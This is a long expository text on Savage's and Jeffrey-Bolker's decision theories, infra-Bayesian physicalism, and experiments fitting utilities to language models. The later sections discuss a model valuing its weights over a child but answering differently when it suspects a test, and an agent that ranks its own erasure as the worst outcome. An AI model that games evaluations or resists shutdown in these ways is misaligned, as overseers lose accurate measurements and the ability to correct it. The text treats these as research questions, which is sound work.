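| Deploy, and the operator grants compute | 0.03 | 10 | 0.30 |
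| Deploy, and the operator refuses | 0.27 | 2 | 0.54 |
| Test, and the operator grants compute | 0.63 | 8 | 5.04 |
| Test, and the operator refuses | 0.07 | 0 | 0 |

Deploying has desirability (0.30 + 0.54)/0.3 = 2.8, and testing has desirability 5.04/0.7 = 7.2. Evidential decision theory gave the same totals earlier. They don't depend on the probability the agent assigns to deploying. If that probability were 0.9, the first two rows would be three times as large, and deploying would have desirability 2.52/0.9, which is still 2.8. The calculation fails only if an act has probability zero, because it then divides zero by zero.

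Jeffrey and Bolker's theory also assigns a desirability to each decision the operator could make. A grant has a desirability of (0.30 + 5.04)/0.66, or about 8.1, and a refusal has a desirability of 0.54/0.34, or about 1.6. Savage's theory assigns no value to either, because it treats them as states.

In Jeffrey's theory, the way we divide up the possibilities also makes no difference. With Savage's formula, the agent should deploy if the states are "grant" and "refuse", but test if they are "the forecast was right" and "the forecast was wrong". With Jeffrey's, both divisions give 2.8 and 7.2, because they are only different groupings of the same four rows.

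### The axioms

Bolker's theorem starts from an agent's preferences among propositions. These must be complete and transitive, as in Savage's theory. They must also be continuous, which roughly means that if a series of propositions approaches a final proposition, the agent's ranking doesn't jump at the end. The other two axioms are more distinctive.

Averaging applies to propositions A and B that can't both be true. If the agent prefers A to B, it must rank "A or B" strictly between them. If it is indifferent between A and B, it must rank "A or B" equally with both. Herrmann (2023), in *Naturalizing Decision Theory*, gives the example of someone who would rather visit the Museum of Jurassic Technology than the Getty Museum. She should like the prospect of visiting one or the other less than a sure visit to the Museum of Jurassic Technology and more than a sure visit to the Getty.

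Impartiality provides a test of whether two propositions are equally probable. Suppose A and B exclude each other and both have desirability 5. We combine each with a third proposition C that excludes both and has probability 0.2 and desirability 10. If A has probability 0.1, then "A or C" has desirability (0.1 × 5 + 0.2 × 10)/0.3, or about 8.3. If B has probability 0.3, then "B or C" has desirability (0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 10)/0.5 = 7. The agent prefers "A or C" because B is more probable than A and so lowers the average more. It would be indifferent only if A and B were equally probable. Impartiality requires this test to give the same answer for every C that the agent doesn't rank equally with A and B.

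Broome finds impartiality unsatisfactory in one respect, because we can only explain why the test works by assuming that the agent already averages desirabilities. But he points out that Savage's P4 has the same weakness, because the reason to accept it also comes from expected utility.

### Propositions without end

Bolker's theorem also requires the algebra to be complete and atomless. In a complete algebra, any set of propositions, even an infinite one, has a combined proposition that is true when at least one of them is. In an atomless algebra, the agent can always divide a possible proposition into more specific ones.

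Broome explains the second demand with one of Savage's own consequences, a refreshing swim with friends. The swimmer might get a cramp, and if he does, he might drown, so how good the swim is depends on how likely these outcomes are. The same is true of every more detailed description of the swim. In an atomless algebra, no proposition is a final consequence with a value of its own.

This removes Savage's difficulty with small worlds. The −20 for "the server goes down" can be an average over short and long outages, and it stays the same if the agent later considers them separately, as long as the agent's probabilities and values don't change.

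If the algebra is complete and atomless and the preferences satisfy the axioms, then by Bolker's theorem there exist a probability measure P and a signed measure v such that the agent likes A at least as much as B exactly when v(A)/P(A) ≥ v(B)/P(B).

A finite machine can't satisfy these demands literally. An atomless algebra has infinitely many propositions, and one that is also complete has too many for a program to describe each one. Coin tosses help, as they did with Savage's P6, because the agent can always divide "I test the update" by the result of the next toss. But a designer doesn't need the theorem to use the formula. She can give the agent probabilities and desirabilities for a finite list of propositions and calculate the rest by averaging.

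### Possible and impossible preferences

Savage's agent must rank every function from states to consequences, while Jeffrey's only has to rank propositions that it can form with "not", "and" and "or". Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory. He imagined asking someone to rank a gamble that brings thermonuclear war next week if a coin lands heads and fine weather if it lands tails. To take the offer seriously, the person would have to change his mind about what causes wars and weather, and his answer would no longer reflect the beliefs the question was meant to measure.

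The same change removes the impossible acts from the earlier examples, such as making a good six-egg omelet with a rotten egg or running a service after being erased.

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory also helps with the agent that cares only about what happens while it is running. In Savage's theory, erasure is a null event for this agent unless it ranks impossible acts. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent can compare "the update spares me" with "the update spares me or erases me". If it prefers the first, it must give erasure some probability, since otherwise it would value the two equally.

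Because the theory has fewer preferences to work with, its principles of consistency are also weaker. Suppose a person would rather receive a billion dollars than have fine weather. According to Savage, she must prefer "war if heads, the money if tails" to "war if heads, fine weather if tails". Herrmann shows that the corresponding rule for "or" can fail. Suppose war has probability 0.001 and desirability −1,000, fine weather has probability 0.5 and desirability 1, and the money has probability 0.000001 and desirability 100. "War or fine weather" is worth about −1, because it would probably mean fine weather. "War or the money" is worth about −999, because it would almost certainly mean war. She therefore prefers "war or fine weather", although she prefers the money to fine weather. Her preferences are consistent because "or" leaves each proposition with its own probability, whereas a coin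 gives both prizes the same chance.

### Subjective naturalism

In *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, Herrmann, Mohseni and Levinstein (2025) argue for Jeffrey and Bolker's theory on the basis that an agent should be able to think of itself as part of the world. They set two conditions on the agent's model. Richness requires it to cover every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, including propositions about the agent itself. Austerity requires it to leave out whatever the agent considers impossible. The view is subjective because both conditions concern the world as the agent believes it to be, whether or not the agent's beliefs about physics are correct.

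By these standards, Savage's theory represents too little about the agent's own acts and allows too many impossible acts. Jeffrey and Bolker's theory can include propositions about the agent, such as "I will deploy" and even "I will assign a probability of 0.4 to a crash tomorrow", alongside propositions about traffic and hardware.

Elliott's argument about states that leave the act open already answers the objection that a state in Savage's theory can include facts about the agent. Levi would reject the richness requirement itself, though it seems natural for a program that can read its own logs.

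Austerity is harder to satisfy exactly. Averaging implies that every proposition in the algebra, apart from the impossible one, has positive probability. If B had probability zero, "A or B" would be worth exactly as much as A, rather than having a value between those of A and B. Broome reports Bolker's answer that the agent can leave such propositions out. Leaving them out prevents the earlier example in which a fault was certain to appear one day although each day had probability zero. But if the agent spreads its probability smoothly over all temperatures, this also removes some things that could happen, such as the temperature at noon being exactly 20 degrees.

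A reader of the 2025 post tested richness with an example in which an agent opens one of two envelopes each morning for a week, without remembering the previous days. One envelope contains $100. The money is placed at random on the first day, and after that it goes into whichever envelope the agent did not open the day before. The agent can't randomize, so it makes the same choice every day. If it thinks the money is more likely to be in the first envelope, it will open that envelope every day, and from the second day on the money will be in the other one. The reader concluded that no probability for "the money is in the first envelope today" makes sense.

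Including the agent's acts in the algebra removes the contradiction. If the agent opens the first envelope, the money is there only if it is the first day and the random placement was lucky, which has a probability of 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14. The probability is the same for the second envelope, so the two acts are equally desirable. The designer still has to give "today" a precise meaning, because the same sentence can be true on one day and false on the next in a single possible world.

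### Frameworks and decision rules

Herrmann and colleagues distinguish a framework, which represents an agent's beliefs and values, from a decision rule, which selects an act. Jeffrey combined his framework with evidential decision theory, the rule "choose the act with the highest desirability", but the framework doesn't require that rule.

We can also apply a causal rule to the table of joint probabilities. If the operator decided yesterday on the basis of a forecast, a causal decision theorist asks what would happen if the agent deployed and his decision stayed the same. She can transfer the probability of each possibility in which the agent tests to the most similar one in which it deploys, so "test, and the operator grants compute" becomes "deploy, and the operator grants compute". The total probability of a grant remains 0.66, so deploying is worth 0.66 × 10 + 0.34 × 2 = 7.28. The same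 procedure for testing gives 0.66 × 8 = 5.28. The causal rule therefore recommends deploying, using the same P and four desirabilities as the evidential rule.

The four rows leave out what causes what. The joint probabilities are the same if the operator watches the agent and then responds, but in that case the causal theorist should test. She needs the causal information to apply her rule, because it affects which possibilities count as most similar. An agent can have beliefs about when the operator decides, but a designer still has to specify how those beliefs affect the transfer.

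The distinction partly answers the causal objection to Jeffrey's theory. Broome gives the example of a self-interested worker deciding whether to join a union. Everyone gains if many people join, but a worker who stays out gets the same benefits without paying dues. Because the workers are alike, his joining is evidence that others will join, so joining has the higher desirability. Broome thinks most people would say that a purely self-interested worker should not join. Broome still accepts desirability as a measure of value, so a designer who agrees with him can keep Jeffrey's framework and replace the rule of maximizing desirability.

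A strict version of austerity may conflict with some causal rules, which require the agent to consider what would happen if it did something it is certain it won't do. Some apparent examples of such reasoning don't conflict with austerity. If an agent enters an empty room and learns that the other room contained $100, "I should have chosen the other room" may only mean that it should choose differently next time. But the agent can't interpret the thought this way if the decision will never come up again.

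### Utility without complete worlds

The change also affects what a utility function is. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski (2020) argues against what he calls reductive utility, the view that a possible world is a complete physical description of the universe and that utility is a function that gives each world a number, which a program could compute as precisely as anyone wants. An agent that cares whether a service is running would then need a function that can detect a running service in a list of particle positions. In Jeffrey and Bolker's theory, the agent can value "the service is running" directly, without knowing the physics or changing its values every time it learns more about it.

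Demski's argument about computation uses a button that an agent can press once. Pressing it on any day is worth 10, and never pressing it is worth −10. We can write each possible world as an endless string, with a 1 on the day the agent presses the button and a 0 on every other day. A program that calculates a world's utility can search the string for a 1 and return 10 if it finds one. If the string contains only zeros, the program searches forever, because no finite number of zeros rules out a 1 later. No other program can do better, so this simple utility function isn't computable.

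The agent can still calculate the desirability of what it might do today without examining an infinite string. Suppose it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that it will never press the button, a 0.25 chance that it will press it on the first day, a 0.125 chance on the second, and so on. At the start, its expected utility is 0. If the first day passes without a press, the chance that it will ever press falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and its expected utility falls to about −3.3. After ten such days, the chance is 1/1,025 and the expected utility is about −9.98. Pressing the button today is always worth 10, so the agent should press it at once.

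Demski prefers a version based on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It treats a statement's probability as the market price of a ticket that pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true. The traders are programs with limited computing time, and the prices are acceptable if no trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. The agent can therefore be unsure whether its source code will ever make it press the button, even though the code already determines the answer.

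In this version, the agent keeps estimating utility as an uncertain quantity and needs no function from worlds to numbers. It can revise its estimates however it likes, as long as they aren't too easy to exploit. This is more realistic than requiring perfect consistency, but it permits a serious mistake. If waiting has some benefit, the agent may put off pressing the button forever while always believing it will press it eventually. Logical induction doesn't guarantee that an agent's beliefs about such endless processes will become correct. Demski regards this as an alignment problem, because the designers could object strongly to what the agent does even though its beliefs are coherent by this standard.

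Demski later said that he had made the reductive view more extreme than necessary. His argument combines three claims: beliefs can be about events instead of complete worlds, values can be too, and utility functions nobody can compute then seem less strange. Someone can accept the first two without caring about the button.

### More than one probability fits

Jeffrey and Bolker's theory avoids impossible acts, but those acts helped make Savage's probabilities unique. In their theory, different probabilities can represent the same preferences.

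To see how, set the scale so that T has desirability 0. Then for suitable numbers a and c, we can replace P and U with

P′(A) = P(A)(1 + cU(A)) and U′(A) = aU(A)/(1 + cU(A)).

The number a must be positive, and so must 1 + cU(A) for every proposition A the agent considers possible. Suppose A and "not A" each have probability 0.5, with desirabilities 1 and −1. If a = 1 and c = 0.2, their probabilities become 0.6 and 0.4, and their desirabilities become 1/1.2, or about 0.833, and −1/0.8 = −1.25. The agent's ranking of all propositions stays the same, as long as every proposition has a desirability above −5 on the original scale. An observer who knows the whole ranking therefore can't tell whether the agent thinks A is more likely than not.

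In the compute example, T has a desirability of 0.3 × 2.8 + 0.7 × 7.2 = 5.88, so we first subtract 5.88 from every desirability. If c = 0.1 and none of the agent's more detailed propositions has a desirability below −4 on the original scale, the probability of a grant can rise from 0.66 to about 0.81. The probability of a grant given testing rises from 0.9 to about 0.96, and the probability given deployment rises from 0.1 to about 0.20, but the agent still prefers testing.

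This ambiguity is separate from the one Aumann raised about Savage's theory, because it arises even if a consequence is worth the same in every state. A's probability stays fixed only if A's desirability is 0, the same as T's. An engineer could therefore identify the agent's probability for a coin toss it doesn't care about, but not for a crash.

Broome points out that P is unique if desirabilities have no upper or lower limit, since any c other than zero would then make some probability zero or negative. Savage's theory can't allow unlimited values, because the agent could attach ever larger prizes to an endless series of coin tosses, creating a gamble with infinite utility. In Jeffrey's theory, the agent isn't free to attach whatever prize it likes to each toss, so unlimited values are possible. But Broome thinks nobody has given an intuitive description of the preferences that lead to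 them.

The other way to make P unique is to use information about the agent's beliefs as well as its preferences. According to Herrmann, Joyce uses the agent's judgments about which propositions are more likely, and Ahmed uses its judgments that two propositions are equally likely. An engineer could ask the agent for these judgments, but she would have to trust the answers.

### Choices and options

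Elliott doubts that Jeffrey's theory is better for inferring beliefs from behavior, because the algebra may not match the propositions the agent has beliefs about, and because a preference between propositions is a mental state, not a choice. The server's logs show whether the agent deployed or tested, but not whether it would rather have light traffic or a sound update, because it can't choose either of those. Savage's extra acts were often impossible, but each was at least supposed to be something an agent could choose.

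Jeffrey's theory also lacks an account of what the agent can choose. "I test the update" and "the traffic is light" are both propositions with probabilities and desirabilities, and nothing in the formula marks the first as an option. Herrmann considers this a remaining failure of richness, because a modeller has to supply the list of acts from outside the theory.

Herrmann's solution is that an agent sees itself as controlling something if its probabilities track its desirabilities. Suppose the agent is about to inspect an update. It expects to become more confident that it will test if the inspection makes testing look better than deploying, and more confident that it will deploy if deploying looks better. It has no such expectation about the traffic, because finding out that light traffic would be useful doesn't make light traffic more likely. Weaker versions of the condition cover an agent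 that can try to do something but may fail. Herrmann leaves open whether tracking is enough for control, but the designer can check whether the agent's own beliefs meet his condition.

### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy reviewed Demski's argument and concluded that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory is neither sufficient nor necessary to solve the problems he raises. It isn't sufficient because it doesn't specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, or how observations change the desirability of those propositions. A full solution would specify both and prove that the resulting agent behaves well.

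Kosoy also doubts that agents need utility functions that nobody can compute, and she shows that calculating with events doesn't always avoid the difficulty. Suppose someone writes a random program by tossing a coin for each bit, and the button goes down on day n if the program stops after exactly n steps. Anyone can find out what happens on day n by running the program for n steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program eventually stops, known as Chaitin's constant, which no program can compute to arbitrary precision. An agent could still make rough estimates, as Demski's version allows, but this example is much less convenient than the one where the probabilities halved each day.

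Kosoy points to infra-Bayesian physicalism, which keeps a utility function, to show that Jeffrey and Bolker's theory isn't necessary. She and Alexander Appel published it in late 2021, and she explained it in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). An infra-Bayesian agent uses a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, and chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected value. It resembles Gilboa and Schmeidler's cautious agent.

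The physicalist part describes how the agent locates itself in the world. The agent's hypotheses cover both the physical state of the universe and the outputs of all possible programs, which it may not know. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines which computations the universe is running. Roughly, the universe runs a computation if its physical state depends on the result. For example, if the universe's physical state depended only on the first digit of pi, the universe would be computing that digit but no others. The agent is located wherever the universe runs its source code, so it doesn't need fixed input and output channels.

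In Kosoy's theory, the agent's values concern which computations the universe runs and what they output. The agent can therefore revise its beliefs about physics without redefining its goals. This is how the theory deals with the problem that led Demski to assign values directly to propositions.

The original theory required that running more computations never make things worse. If an agent cared only about seeing a red room and seeing a green room, seeing both had to be at least as good as seeing one, and seeing neither had to be the worst outcome. An agent that cared only about its own experiences could never regard anything as worse than its own erasure, which would be worrying in a system that people may need to shut down. Kosoy considered this requirement's conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) presents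 new definitions that remove the requirement.

Researchers have also begun to test the infra-Bayesian decision rule without the physicalist part. In a 2026 implementation, the agent's worst-case shortfall from the best policy was smaller than that of standard reinforcement learning agents in an environment where it couldn't assign precise probabilities. In Newcomb's problem, the agent took only the closed box, which is the optimal strategy. When the operator on the server acts on a forecast, the corresponding choice is to test the update.

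## Judging what the theorem shows about an actual AI system

People who call an AI system an expected utility maximizer may be making any of three claims. The representation claim is that the system chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility under some probability and utility functions. The psychological claim is that these functions describe beliefs and values that the system has, and that those beliefs and values help explain what it does. The convergence claim is that a capable enough system will come to choose this way even if nobody designs it to.

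Savage's theorem supports only the representation claim, and only for an agent whose ranking of acts satisfies the postulates. It does not show how the agent arrives at that ranking or whether a more capable agent would have a similar one.

Even the representation claim needs more evidence than an observer usually has. Suppose the agent on the server is a single line of code that always tests. Its choice in the update example is consistent with any probability of a fault above 3/28. But the theorem doesn't apply to this agent, because it doesn't rank the other fourteen acts.

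The representation claim also has a version that is true of every system and therefore uninformative. We can always define a utility function that gives 1 to whatever the system does in each situation and 0 to anything else. A robot that only twitches maximizes this function. To make the claim informative, an engineer has to fix the list of consequences before looking at the system's choices, and then check whether the fitted probabilities and utilities predict new choices.

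### From fitting choices to having beliefs

Meacham and Weisberg, in *Rejecting Representationalism*, object to inferring the psychological claim from the representation claim. We can represent a bank machine as a tireless human teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine a Sherlock Holmes who maximizes expected utility, then acquires the beliefs and values of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his old preferences among acts. The theorem assigns him the same probability and utility as before, although these no longer describe his mind. A machine could be like this if its developers retrained the part that makes forecasts but left it choosing from a stored list of old decisions.

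The uniqueness of P doesn't show that a program stores P, because P is unique only among probabilities. Meacham and Weisberg give a function that turns each probability p below 1 into 1/(1 − p) − 2. It turns 0.2 into −0.75 and 0.8 into 3, which keeps the order but breaks the rules of probability. A program could store −0.75 for "faulty" and 3 for "sound", and make exactly the same choices by using a formula other than expected utility.

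The philosopher Lyle Zynda would say that the two sets of numbers describe the same beliefs, because only the ranking of events is real. Meacham and Weisberg reply that a ranking leaves out how much more likely a person finds one event than another, which helps explain, for example, how long she hesitates before betting on it.

The psychological claim depends on a premise that Meacham and Weisberg call Representation Accuracy. It holds that if exactly one probability and utility fit an agent's preferences, they are the agent's actual beliefs and values. They think this premise lacks empirical support, because people regularly violate the postulates. For example, many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to save the same $10 on a computer. We therefore have no evidence about the minds of agents that satisfy the postulates exactly. Such an agent might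 still have utilities that vary with the state, and then the theorem would assign it the wrong probability.

A functionalist can reply that a belief is anything that plays the role of a belief, whatever it is made of. If the server's agent acts on a 0.2 probability of a fault in every bet, and revises that probability correctly when it gets new evidence, then something in the agent plays that role. The bank machine fails this test because it resembles a teller only in a few transactions.

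Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, describes a stronger view, which he considers orthodox, that having certain probabilities and utilities just is having preferences that match them. He objects that an agent could then never fail to act on its probabilities and utilities. An engineer could not say that the agent gave a fault a probability of 0.2 and deployed anyway because of a bug. She would have to say that the agent never had the probabilities and utilities she attributed to it.

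Meacham and Weisberg also point out that beliefs do more than guide choices. They arise from perception, last in memory and cause fear. A functionalist can accept this and include these other roles in the definition of belief. The relevant evidence for an AI system might then include its stated forecasts and internal computations. This seems to be the better kind of functionalism, but Savage's theorem contributes much less to it, because the theorem uses only preferences among acts. The theorem's P is also at best a partial model of an agent's beliefs, since it doesn't cover the agent's own acts.

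### Exploiting an incoherent agent

The usual argument for the convergence claim is that others can exploit an incoherent agent. Suppose an agent prefers plan A to plan B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one credit to switch to a plan it prefers. If it starts with A, a trader can sell it C, then B, then A again, leaving it with its original plan and three fewer credits. If such losses lead developers to replace or retrain the agent, or lead the agent to correct itself, its preferences may become transitive, as P1 requires.

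A similar argument supports P2. Suppose an agent makes the common choices with Ellsberg's urn, preferring a bet on red to one on green, but "green or blue" to "red or blue". It holds a ticket that pays $100 for "red or blue", and pays a trader $1 to exchange it for a ticket on "green or blue". The trader then draws a ball and reveals only whether it is blue. If it is, the agent wins $100, but is $1 worse off than if it had kept its original ticket. If it isn't, the agent pays another $1 to exchange its ticket for one on red. It now has the same chance of winning as with its original ticket, but has lost $2.

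This trick works only if the agent makes a new decision at each step. An agent that chooses a whole policy at the start, as Savage's does, can keep to "green or blue", refuse the second exchange and avoid the certain loss. Similarly, an agent with cyclic preferences can refuse any trade that would return it to an earlier plan and leave it with fewer credits than it had then.

The same rule protects an agent that violates P1 because it can't compare some options. Suppose it can't rank a faster service against a more private one. A trader might get it to exchange the faster service for the more private one, and then exchange that for a slightly worse version of the faster one. If the agent remembers what it started with, it can refuse the second trade. It therefore doesn't need complete preferences to avoid exploitation.

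Exploitation arguments also rely on act-state independence. The agent described earlier, which could improve its chance of success at a job by making an extra effort, values a bet on success at 0.7 and a bet on failure at 0.4. These prices look incoherent because they add up to 1.1, while the two bets together pay out only 1. But a trader can't profit by selling the agent both bets. Once it holds the bet on success, adding the bet on failure would guarantee it a total of 1 without effort, so the second bet is worth only 1 − 0.7 = 0.3 to it, and it pays at most 1 for both.

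A trader also can't offer an act that is impossible to carry out. The threat of exploitation therefore gives an agent no reason to rank every act, or to divide events as finely as P6 requires. Even an agent that satisfies all seven postulates isn't fully protected, because it can be indifferent between an act and another that is certain to turn out worse.

How much pressure an agent faces to satisfy Savage's postulates depends on the trades it meets in training and use. A chess program can be very hard to beat without having preferences about anything outside the game. The exploitation argument makes it plausible that a capable agent will avoid repeated, obvious losses in the situations it encounters, but it doesn't show that the agent will satisfy the postulates in every situation.

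### Fitting utilities to language models

Experiments can test the representation claim more directly. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from "You receive $10" to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and tested 23 language models on them. Each question described two outcomes and asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". They presented the outcomes in both orders and, in most experiments, asked each question ten times. Because 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, they used a procedure that chose the most informative pairs to ask about.

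Their statistical model gives each outcome x a utility that varies randomly around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that a language model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 1, the language model should choose x about 76% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues report that larger models had more consistent preferences. For the largest ones, the chance that preferences among three outcomes formed a cycle was below 1%, compared with 25% for a model that tossed a coin for each pair. The fitted utilities also predicted larger models' choices more accurately. More capable models gave lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100, utilities closer to the average utility of their prizes. When questions called for a free written answer, the largest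 models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

These results support the representation claim for the listed outcomes. The trend with model size also somewhat supports the convergence claim, without relying on exploitation. But the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the trend doesn't show what caused it. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models' utilities resemble each other because the models share training data.

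They also report evidence that bears on the psychological claim. They could predict the utilities from the models' internal activity, more accurately in larger models. This shows that the models contain information about the utilities, but not that they use it when they choose.

Some answers depended on the order of the options. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it tended to pick "A" whichever outcome that was, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to pick "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as indifference, because counting such answers as a 50–50 split made the utilities fit better. But a model that couldn't compare the outcomes might answer the same way. One way to tell the difference is to add $10 to one option. An indifferent agent should then choose that option, but one that can't compare the outcomes may still have no preference.

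*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeated the procedure with 136 to 168 outcomes in each subject area, typically asking each model about 9,100 questions per area. One check was whether saving more members of the same religion, species or country received a higher utility. The average rank correlation between the number saved and the utility was 0.9998, where 1 is perfect. This is a weak test, since a model that only compared the numbers would also pass. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) applied the method to all 10,296 pairs of 144 scenarios, asking about each pair ten times.

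An AI system's choices among gambles don't always fit expected utility theory. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025) examined how Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a fairly small model, ranked gambles with three possible outcomes. The model's rankings fit neither expected utility theory nor cumulative prospect theory, a standard account of how people deviate from expected utility.

### Adding the models' probabilities

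Savage's theory concerns beliefs as well as values, so Helzner (2026) fitted both in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*. He had GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet choose which insurance claim to investigate in one task, and choose among urns like Ellsberg's, with prizes from $0 to $3, in another. He ran each task at five settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. This made 20 conditions with about 300 choices each.

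Helzner measured how closely the choices followed expected utility. In his formula, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(αU), where U is its expected utility on a scale from 0 to 1. If α is 0, the choices are random. If α is 20 and two options have expected utilities of 0.6 and 0.5, the agent chooses the better one about 88% of the time.

For GPT-4o on the urns, the estimate of α fell from about 110 at the lowest temperature to about 52 at the highest. It also fell in the insurance task. Helzner found no clear trend for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but says that his study could have missed one as large as GPT-4o's. He does not conclude that either model is more rational. The models wrote the assessments they based their choices on, so α measures the assessing and choosing together.

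The choices did not reveal the models' beliefs. In the insurance task, Helzner's description of beliefs had 64 adjustable numbers, and the choices could determine at most 29 independent combinations of them. More choices among the same 30 claims wouldn't have helped. This adds to the earlier difficulty that different probabilities can fit the same choices if utilities vary with the state.

One solution is to ask the model for its probabilities before inferring its values from its decisions. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) does this, treating the stated probability as a stand-in for the model's belief and checking whether other ways of asking change the results.

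Experimenters can test whether a model's stated probabilities function as beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) did this with medical diagnosis tasks. If a stated probability summarizes all the information about a disease that the model uses to decide, other details of the case should not help predict its decision once we know that probability. The stated probabilities often failed this test, though only slightly for the strongest models. The models' choices still often moved in the right direction as the stated risk rose.

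*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of completing a task and to decide whether to accept a contract for it. The models' decisions approximately maximized expected utility given their estimates. This supports the psychological claim better than the decisions alone would, because the estimates are separate evidence. But a model can affect its own success, so its estimate may depend on whether it expects to try.

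### Language models facing similar agents

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on five games. All nine played the Prisoner's Dilemma, where, as in the earlier game between twins, refusing to cooperate is better whatever the other player does. The researchers told each model how similar the other player was to it, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and collected ten answers at each level.

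When the question didn't mention similarity, all the models except GPT-4o almost never cooperated. With similarity scores, six models never cooperated at 0%, reached full cooperation at scores between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT 5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but stopped cooperating at higher scores. GPT-4o's choices remained close to random.

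With only ten answers per step, small differences between steps may be due to chance. If a model's true rate of cooperation is 50%, its measured rate will typically be off by about 16 percentage points. The changes from 0% to 100% are much too large to be sampling error.

As in Newcomb's problem, whether cooperating fits Savage's formula depends on the choice of states. Refusing dominates if the states are the other player's choices. Suppose instead that the states are "we choose alike" and "we choose differently". Let b be the probability of choosing alike. With the payoffs from the game between twins, cooperating is worth 5b and refusing is worth b + 7(1 − b) = 7 − 6b, so cooperating is better if b is above 7/11, about 0.64.

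Kundu and colleagues found that most models that did such calculations instead assumed that a player who doesn't copy them will refuse. Under that assumption, refusing is worth 1 and cooperating is worth 5b, so cooperating is better whenever b is above 0.2. A model told that the similarity is 50% could therefore choose either act and still be maximizing expected utility, depending on how it understands the score.

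The scores may also have worked as a hint. Some models cooperated even when the experimenters told them the score was unavailable, and Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded to scores that were random noise. Models also cooperated less in a game with more than two players.

Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7 on attitudes toward problems of this type. In those evaluations, more capable models were more favorable to evidential decision theory. A model's attitude toward a theory is weaker evidence than its choices, and capable models made opposite choices in Kundu and colleagues' own experiment.

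### Four checks on an experiment

Before treating fitted numbers as an agent's beliefs and values, an engineer can ask four questions that correspond to the assumptions of Savage's setup.

| Check | Sign of failure | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Who fixed the states and outcomes? | The results change when someone divides the possibilities differently | Fix several lists in advance and use each to predict new choices |
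| Could the answer affect or reveal the state? | Choices change when the system has reason to think it is being tested | Present the same choice in ordinary work, and estimate each state's probability separately for each act |
| Did the system have to rank impossible options? | An option's rank changes when it is reworded as something the system could have | Remove or reword such options and fit the utilities again |
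| Could the value of a prize vary with the state? | Different prizes imply different probabilities | Measure the prize's value in each state with lotteries that have known odds |

We can apply these checks to *Utility Engineering*. Mazeika and colleagues didn't design the experiment around the checks, so we have to infer most of the answers from their method.

The experimenters wrote the outcomes, and most questions involve no states. The model compares two descriptions as if each were certain to be true, which tests whether its preferences are transitive but not whether they satisfy P2 or P4. The experimenters ask the model which state of the world it would prefer, so the options resemble Jeffrey's propositions more than Savage's acts. One reported result also fits Jeffrey's theory well. The utility of "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028" is roughly the average of the utilities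 of individual candidates winning, weighted by their chances, as Bolker's averaging axiom would lead us to expect.

A model could easily guess that a question with only two permitted answers is a test. One of the published questions asks it to choose between saving OpenAI's model weights from deletion and saving a child from a terminal illness. Suppose a model assigns 2 more units of utility to saving the weights than to saving the child, but expects to gain 5 units from giving the acceptable answer in a test. If t is the probability it assigns to being tested, it will choose the child when 5t > 2(1 − t), or when t is above about 0.29. An observer who ignored the possibility of a test would then wrongly conclude that the model values saving the child more. If developers trained the model on its answers, the answer would also affect what happened next.

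Mazeika and colleagues translated the questions, changed the wording and labels, and placed questions after long software engineering records. The rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini changed little. This makes it less likely that the utilities come from accidents of wording, but a model could recognize every version as a test.

Some of the outcomes, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, are impossible for a language model. The model might answer as if it were a person, or it might consider whether a user would like a kayak. A consistent ranking doesn't show which of these questions it answered. An engineer could replace the kayak with something the model can use, such as extra computing time, and see whether the utilities of the other outcomes stay the same.

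The lotteries with stated odds largely avoid the problem of varying value, as long as $100 is worth the same however the lottery turns out. Questions about delayed payments are more doubtful. Mazeika and colleagues offered models $1,000 immediately or another sum up to five years later, and took the answers to show how much the models discount the future. But if a model is indifferent between $1,000 now and $2,000 in a year, that could mean either that it values later money half as much or that it thinks there is only a 0.5 chance it will still be able to use the money.

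An engineer can test the server's agent more directly, because she can give it real choices. She plants faults in a known fraction q of the updates, tells the agent what q is, and lets it deploy or test each one. With the utilities in the original table, it should switch from deploying to testing when q passes about 0.107. She can then make testing slower, so that testing a sound update is worth 6 instead of 7. Compared with testing, deploying now gains 4 if the update is sound and still loses 25 if it is faulty, so the switch should move to 4/29, or about 0.138. If it does, the fitted utilities have predicted a choice that she didn't use to fit them. She should mix the planted faults with real ones, in case the agent behaves differently when it recognizes a test.
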